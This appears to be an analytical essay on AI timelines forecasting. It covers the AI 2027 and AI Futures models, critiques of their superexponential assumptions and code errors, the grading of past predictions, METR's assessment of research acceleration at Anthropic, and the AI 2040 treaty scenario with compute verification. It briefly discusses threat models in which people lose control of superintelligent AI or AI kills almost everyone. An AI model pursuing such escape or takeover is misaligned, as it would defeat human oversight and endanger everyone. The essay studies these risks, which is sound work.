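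The next gap, to superintelligence in every field, is estimated at 95 years of human work, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to a million years. The huge multipliers reduce such estimates to months, and no one has ever observed a multiplier of 250. The calculation makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it gives little independent evidence that takeoff would be fast.

### The superexponential assumption

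Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether time horizons would keep doubling at a constant rate. Lifland assigned a 45% probability to a constant rate (exponential growth), 45% to doublings that get faster ("superexponential" growth), and 10% to a slowdown. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even without help from AI.

This small-looking change has a drastic effect. If the first doubling takes D months, the total time for all the doublings that follow is

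D + 0.9D + 0.81D + 0.729D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. When the first takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 passes every possible threshold by December 2028. Reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon takes 37 months, compared with 73 at a constant doubling time, and reaching Jurkovic's six-week horizon takes 29 instead of 45. The gap between them shrinks from 28 months to about eight.

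The starting point hardly affects the date either. Suppose the best AI in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The horizon would have to double about 36 times just to reach 15 minutes, yet the curve would still reach Lifland's threshold within 45 months, about eight months later than before.

The 10% reduction in time per doubling does matter, and there was very little evidence for it. The limit rises to 90 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and falls to 30 months if each takes 15% less.

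### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, published a long critique of the timelines model. Titotal objected to the weight on superexponential growth and pointed out that the predicted date of an infinite horizon did not depend on the current horizon. Titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's few data points but imply completely different futures. Finally, titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a good record against data, and that the polished graphs made this model look more rigorous than it was.

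Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in late 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They conceded that their thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when they published, but said they should have given it more weight.

Their main argument is that if an AI can be better than people at coding tasks of every length, the time horizon curve must eventually bend upwards. No task would be too long for such an AI, so its horizon would be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. This argument works only if the horizon is defined relative to people. Some critics treat it as a measure of how difficult a task is in itself, in which case an infinite horizon makes no sense, since some task will always be too hard.

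Even on the authors' definition, the argument shows only that the curve bends eventually. It could stay almost straight from 15 minutes to several months, the range that determines the forecast. Lifland's other argument applies more directly to this range. Long projects depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long project to another better than specialised knowledge does. An AI that can manage a year's work may therefore need little more to manage two. One could reply that AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

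Lifland tested the 10% rule against his own coding experience by estimating how much harder each doubling should be. He expected the speed-up to become substantial at horizons between weeks and months, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he could not find a better formula that was as simple, though he changed the median reduction to 8% for the next model.

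On the starting point, the authors replied that anyone who lowers today's horizon should also lengthen today's doubling time. How easily the horizon doubles should depend on how capable the AI is, so a system with a one-millisecond horizon would still be on the slow part of the curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast remains just as sensitive to the doubling time and the percentage, and METR's data could not determine either one.

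The critique also led the authors to find a clear error in their code. When run backwards, the model implied that AI had made past research slower than it would have been without AI. The code interpolated the whole progress multiplier instead of only the part above 1. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, it gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87, so it greatly exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. Correcting this moved the median by nine months.

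Lifland had already revised the model in May, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change accounted for each improvement in algorithms taking more research than the last, which pushed the time-horizon method's forecast back 13 months. With all the corrections, the method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

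The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The authors agreed that the RE-Bench step basically had no point and dropped it from the next model. They apologised for publicising a graph of horizon growth that their model had not produced and that contained a separate bug. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

They argued that the model was still worth using, because someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland's forecast at publication partly supports this. He had put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than either method, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. The adjustment turned out to be sensible, but it came from his judgement rather than the model. A reader who relied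 only on the model's output would have been misled by more than two years.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined timelines and takeoff in one simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

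In the simulation, a company's programmers, researchers and computing power produce better algorithms. Together with more chips, these raise effective compute, which makes the company's AI more capable. The AI then does more of the research. The model runs this loop many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates, and it has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This ends with the Automated Coder (AC), AI for which a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's exact version, the AC does as much coding as the human staff could do without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. This is easier to meet than the definition of the superhuman coder, which also had to be thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous.
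2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and can also do all the coding. Human researchers are then obsolete.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** With research fully automated, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. One milestone on the way is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation. The authors call their translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

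The model separates coding from taste because they run into different limits. As in *AI 2027*, extra coders soon run short of chips for experiments, and each adds less than the last. The model treats having 100 times as many coders as roughly equivalent to making the original coders ten times as fast. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep progress going when more code is no longer enough.

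Whether there is an explosion depends on whether taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median parameters, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The process would slow down unless the company also got more chips. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. In the older takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before, so an explosion was almost certain with its median settings.

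With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the 2025 time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one almost five years later, in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it fully automates coding, and one each to the computing power that experiments need, slower growth in chips and staff, and updated parameters. Most of the change therefore came from fixing errors in the old model, which had mostly pushed its dates earlier, and relatively little came from observing AI in the meantime.

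The rebuilt model assumes that the supply of training data keeps up with algorithms, and it does not represent AI designing and making chips. Lifland thought that data shortages would probably delay automated coding, and that AI's work on chips could speed up what follows. He added about a year and a half to the model's date for the AC, mainly in case the model contained more mistakes.

### Extending the time horizon

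Effective compute is a theoretical quantity, and nobody knows how much of it an AC requires. The model therefore needs an "anchor", something measurable that can be extrapolated to the AC. Until August 2026, the anchor was METR's 80% time horizon.

A simple calculation gives a date without the full model. If the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours in May 2026 and an AC needs a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which takes about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, the AC arrives 37 months later, in June 2029.

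Kokotajlo had used the same doubling time and one-year requirement that spring, but his median was a year earlier, in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This was mainly because he did not expect the doubling time to stay at four months. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the same 9.3 doublings take 27 months, which brings the date forward to August 2028. His model also assumed that AI would speed up research in the meantime, partly offset by slower growth in chips and staff. By August he had moved his median to November 2027, after the project had added other anchors.

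The disagreement over superexponential growth therefore matters as much as ever. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time and kept his other parameters the same, his date for the AC became five years later, 2034. With the faster four-month doubling time of recent models, the date was 2030. He warned that this comparison was not quite fair, because someone who rejects the superexponential curve should probably also interpret time horizons differently and choose another threshold.

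The threshold is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether an AC would need a horizon of a hundred years. In April 2026 he cut his median estimate of the threshold from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the constant rate. It is reasonable to revise a guess after seeing a better model, but neither the old threshold nor the new one came from METR's data.

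He had other worries about the measurements. The people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. The way METR fits its curve can shorten a model's reported horizon when the model improves on some tasks. And long tasks are so expensive to build and time that he feared METR would have basically given up by 2027, when forecasters would most want to know whether the trend was changing.

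METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the anchor. Its author suspected that time horizon was "too poorly defined" to determine how quickly doublings get easier. The author also suspected that even rough estimates of uplift (how many times faster people work with AI than without it) could narrow the range much more. The simpler model does not include research taste as a separate skill, so it forecasts automation but not takeoff.

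### Extending uplift

Kokotajlo had wanted to use coding uplift since at least December 2025, but he lacked a reliable series of measurements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made coding uplift the preferred anchor, although the measurements were still poor.

Uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1. If uplift is now U and (uplift − 1) doubles every T months, then after t months

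uplift = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t/T).

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, an AC-level uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the AC. The table shows how the date changes when one input is varied at a time.

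| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |

The full model requires an uplift of 32 in its median case. Kokotajlo used 20 because the full model doesn't account for the possibility that AI may complete some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. The choice makes a difference of less than four months, which is an advantage over using time horizons, where plausible thresholds range from a month to a century.

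The current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study published in February 2026 found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which would imply somewhat more for coding alone. The same calculation gives 2027 or 2029, depending on which estimate is used.

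The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If those figures are taken literally, the portion of uplift above 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later survey followed the release of an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the trend was slower.

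The authors accepted that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimated doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but not if their exaggeration has grown as the tools improved. There is reason to worry about this, since an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimated how much AI sped them up.

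Uplift could also stop growing exponentially for a simpler reason, which is that further gains require AI to take over the parts of an engineer's job that it now does worst, including whatever engineers still do to check its work. Raising uplift from 2 to 20 means going from saving half the time a job used to take to saving 95% of it. The authors, however, expect growth to be somewhat faster than exponential, though they say this matters much less here than it does for time horizons. The calculation also covers only coding, so the full model is still needed to estimate how soon AI acquires research taste.

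### Extending revenue

The revenue anchor uses what customers pay for AI as a sign of how much useful work AI can do. The August model uses this anchor, like the others, to set the effective compute that an AC requires.

The AI Futures Project had described the basic extrapolation in December 2025. The leading AI companies then had annual revenue of about $20 billion, and it was growing about 4.1-fold a year. If growth continues at that rate, revenue after n years is

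$20 billion × 4.1^n.

It reaches $100 trillion, the majority of the world economy, after about six years, at the end of 2031. This assumes that AI will earn most of the world's income only when it can do most of the world's work.

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, and customers have a reason not to pay for AI that doesn't help them. But the authors admitted that nobody knows what revenue corresponds to AGI, and an AC could arrive long before AI takes over the economy. A threshold of $1 trillion would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2028. The growth rate matters even more. If revenue only doubled each year, it would not reach $100 trillion until 2038, and growth in every previous fast-growing technology industry has eventually levelled off. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt AI, none of which measures what the AI can do. A company that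 keeps its best system for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, could have an AC that earns no revenue.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, and took this as a "somewhat encouraging" sign that the forecast was robust. Reassuringly, the result does not seem to depend solely on a shaky definition of time horizon. But the three anchors are far from independent. The same people chose the thresholds, the same simulation turns each anchor into a date, and all three trends rose steeply during the same surge in coding agents. If that surge slows, all three dates will move later.

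The August version also accounts for companies having to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Its dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation could make the dates wrong even if the model is right about the technology. Each author chose their own parameters and weights for the anchors, then adjusted the result by judgement. Their medians for the AC ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

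## How the forecasts have compared with events

By early 2026, enough time had passed to check two of Kokotajlo's forecasts, his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* and the opening months of *AI 2027*. People still did most AI research in the years these checks cover, so the checks are better evidence of how well he predicts near-term technology than of whether he is right about an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, METR published an inside look at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates sharply forward in response.

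### The 2021 essay

A forum post, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded the essay's predictions for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The grader found 35 statements that could reasonably count as predictions. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were right, compared with seven of the sixteen for 2024. Accuracy should fall over time in a story like this, because each year builds on the one before.

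The grader also scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness. Isaac Asimov had averaged 0.82 when the research firm Arb scored older futurists on the same scale. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the grader accepted that the comparison was somewhat unfair.

Many of the predictions, such as "In 2022, the hype is building", were too vague to score with much confidence. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. The grading was also not wholly independent, because the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

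Another reader could easily have scored some of the predictions differently. The essay predicted that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024, and the grader listed this among its most impressive successes. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) counted the same prediction as wrong because companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

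Other successes are easier to verify. The essay put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A commenter on the grading pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo also foresaw that developers would get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves and by having several agents check one another's work. He told Collier that he had started from the technology of 2021, worked out the obvious next step each time, and been lucky with the exact years.

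Some of his predictions were too late. As Astral Codex Ten noted, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and an AI played Diplomacy well in 2022 rather than 2025. He also expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

Kokotajlo did worse on chip factories and politics. The essay predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened. The grader found seven that had opened since 2022, none of which could make the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo also said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had imagined liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026, each group with its own AI. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than his social ones, and that he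 had tended to underestimate what AI could do.

Collier asked how much she should believe *AI 2027* because of this record. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo replied. For the 2021 essay, he had to anticipate the steps from predicting text to chatbots, then to written reasoning and agents. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but more technological change, including new architectures and AI that automates its own development. He thought the greater change should generally make that period harder to predict.

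### The grading of *AI 2027*

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, found events about one month behind the scenario. Everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Because the scenario had only appeared in April, this meant events had taken six months to cover what it described in five, moving at about 83% of the predicted pace. The reviewer also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

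In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, published a fuller assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. Its valuation therefore grew at roughly a third of the forecast pace.

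Accuracy varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. For METR's 80% time horizon, the multiplier was 1.04 against a typical run of the original model with *AI 2027*'s dates, and 0.66 against the faulty graph that the authors had publicised. The first figure is a fairer test of the model, but the second better reflects what readers who had seen only the graph were led to expect.

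Lifland and Kokotajlo combined results by category and concluded that progress on the numerical measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave more favorable figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought this was a worse guide, since it gives more weight to categories with many predictions.

In *AI 2027*, full automation of coding leads to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's authors also allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%, though the analysis was preliminary. At that pace, and without the allowance for slower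 growth, the period would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The authors graded themselves more generously on the scenario's descriptions, judging most of them to be on pace. *AI 2027* had said that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors did not think this had happened very much, and an outside grader might have called the prediction half right. They accepted it in spirit because people were using agents with increasing autonomy.

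A more serious objection is that the average hid the most important measure. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, uplift from AI in software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is some evidence that customers found the systems useful. But the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up research, which it was still doing far less than the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the shortfall mainly to having overestimated uplift at the start of 2025.

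### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are easy to misread because the milestone they forecast changes from one update to the next. The Automated Coder (AC) should arrive before the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also needs research taste. The table gives each man's medians.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | not given here |
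| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | not given here | 2030 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025. In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected the AC later than he had once expected the whole intelligence explosion, and Lifland's date for the AC was two years later than his old date for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone. The forecasts then moved earlier during 2026. When Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened them in April, they cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. They also cited their own grading of the scenario, because at 65% of its pace the AC would arrive in 2028. They gave a little weight to company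 researchers who still expected automated research soon.

The August changes were fairly small, and Lifland and colleagues described them as "slightly shorter". The November changes were larger. Lifland's median for the SAR moved forward by about three years in less than three months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models.

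METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test scores into one number. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the models' gains had risen from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

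Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The first explanation would considerably weaken the case for a doubling.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this guess substantially uncertain.

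Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that those using the company's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. The figure came from informal polls and interviews. If it is even roughly right, most of the extra work did not lead to faster progress, which fits a shortage of chips for experiments. The employees may also have been exaggerating.

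METR found that human researchers still ran the process and that most of the acceleration came from them using AI as an assistant. It saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and it found no evidence of a bottleneck big enough to prevent further acceleration.

### From twice the pace to a superhuman researcher

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's two central figures give the same answer. The measured rate is 1.9, so the extra speed is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of it:

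1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

With the same 80%, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a result between about 1.2 and 2.6, and the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers gives 1.3.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because their work is only part of what drives progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If so, reality had overtaken the scenario on the measure where it had been furthest behind in February.

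This was very unlikely under their August model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of a pace of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. In the model, a large overall speed-up normally requires AI to have good research taste as well. The forecasters looked at several changes that might explain the error but reached no firm conclusion.

They then tried several ways of dating the SAR:

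| Method | When the SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
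| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is probably the most persuasive because it does not require progress to accelerate further. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027. The second and third methods also leave out further speed-up from automation, but the second relies on self-reports that may be too high.

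The last method keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate. In the median matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is a lot to infer from a speed-up that METR attributed mostly to assistance. When the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR arrived later because the runs that met both conditions had been accelerating less steeply.

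The methods agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because most of them use data from one company over one year. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 is also a problem, because it treats the mismatch as entirely the model's error. If a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, but the observation may be too, especially when its source describes it as highly uncertain.

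All the authors concluded that the SAR would likely arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, though the authors wanted companies to do so. Kokotajlo wrote, "I am scared, sad, and angry." The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

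### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions had affected them. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered the specific grounds for ruling out training compute, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check two of the claims that matter most to a forecast of rapid takeoff.

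Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

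This is a reasonable defence of withholding methods, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR relies on Anthropic for access, which worried some critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took the findings very seriously, also said the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence. However, in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

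### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam objected to the forecasts on different grounds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their employees' work with AI. At an 80% success rate, the AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure, and the original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times too high.

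Part of this gap was expected. METR times generally skilled programmers on tidy tasks, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledged that *AI 2027* had warned about the difference. Lifland's original conversion from real work to METR's tasks had in effect allowed for a factor of 20, which is not far from the 33 and 41 that Naam found but well short of 100.

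A constant gap would only delay the predicted events. Naam pointed out that even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. His stronger claim is that the gap is growing. He found that from June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Five months is a short period, but this finding directly measures the kind of work an automated researcher would have to do.

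Naam's data are consistent with METR's estimate of the current pace, because researchers can get a great deal of help from an AI that reliably does only short tasks if they break up the work and check the results. The data are stronger evidence against a SAR in 2027, because a SAR would have to manage long research projects without that supervision. But the data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not published anything as detailed, so it is unclear whether its systems are better.

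Naam also questioned the cause of the acceleration, arguing that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with the leading companies. He cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis did not determine AI's share. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but spending covers more than training compute, and METR's guess of 80% leaves only a fifth of the speed-up for everything else.

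### How far other forecasters moved

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

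Zvi was also puzzled that METR's report had surprised so many forecasters. Six weeks earlier, he noted, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Forecasters who had believed Anthropic's estimate would have had less to revise in November. The AI Futures Project's large revision therefore partly reflects greater trust in that estimate once METR had examined it.

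Newer evidence is more limited. *2027*, in the personal newsletter The Random Archivist, reported that OpenAI had rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in a system card released in mid-November. Such a rating would fit the trend, but it describes the model's capabilities and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

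## AI 2040: Plan A and the case for a negotiated slowdown

In one ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other a few people control it. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario it would prefer. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean and Halstead wrote the scenario with Ryan Greenblatt.

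In their announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called the proposal "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. They do not expect governments to adopt it, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes wise choices in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and cheats when it would benefit.

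"AI 2040: Plan A" starts from the view that most AI policies look worse once someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, and it is meant to test its own proposal this way. The proposal had to deal with two dangers. People might lose control of superintelligent AI, or a handful of people might keep control of it and so become more powerful than any government. A slowdown alone would address only the first danger.

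### The agreement with China

Neither the United States nor China wants to slow down while the other catches up or pulls ahead. In "AI 2040: Plan A", a US president who has watched AI development get out of control offers China joint regulation, and China accepts. Its leaders share some of America's worries about the technology. They are also behind in the race, so an agreement that keeps the two countries level would improve their position.

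This reasoning assumes that America is still well ahead in 2029. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out that a treaty would be harder to get if America lost its lead. America gives up more than China does under the treaty, and the authors expect America's leading AI companies to oppose it strongly.

Both countries begin by declaring their computing power. The whole world then stops training new models but keeps using existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

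The authors also considered a complete halt, which they call Plan S, and think it might even be better. Their main worry is that the treaty wouldn't last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the authors think an AI halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, restarting the race in worse conditions. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a dangerous system needed only hardware a university could afford. The authors therefore want to use the time the deal provides to make AI safe. Someone who trusts the treaty more, or expects less help from more capable AI, should prefer Plan S.

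### What inspectors would count

Each country would have to assume the other was trying to cheat. Inspectors would need to find nearly all the AI chips, then check what those chips were doing.

New chips are fairly easy to control because few companies design them and few factories can make them. Both governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in huge data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records. According to Alexander, the authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The owners would then move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors could work.

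Counting chips does not reveal whether they are training a forbidden model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even totals, such as the share of computing power that goes to training, tell inspectors too little to catch covert development. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more detailed check:

1. Devices called network taps record the data that passes between machines.
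2. The operator commits to these records before knowing which of them inspectors will examine.
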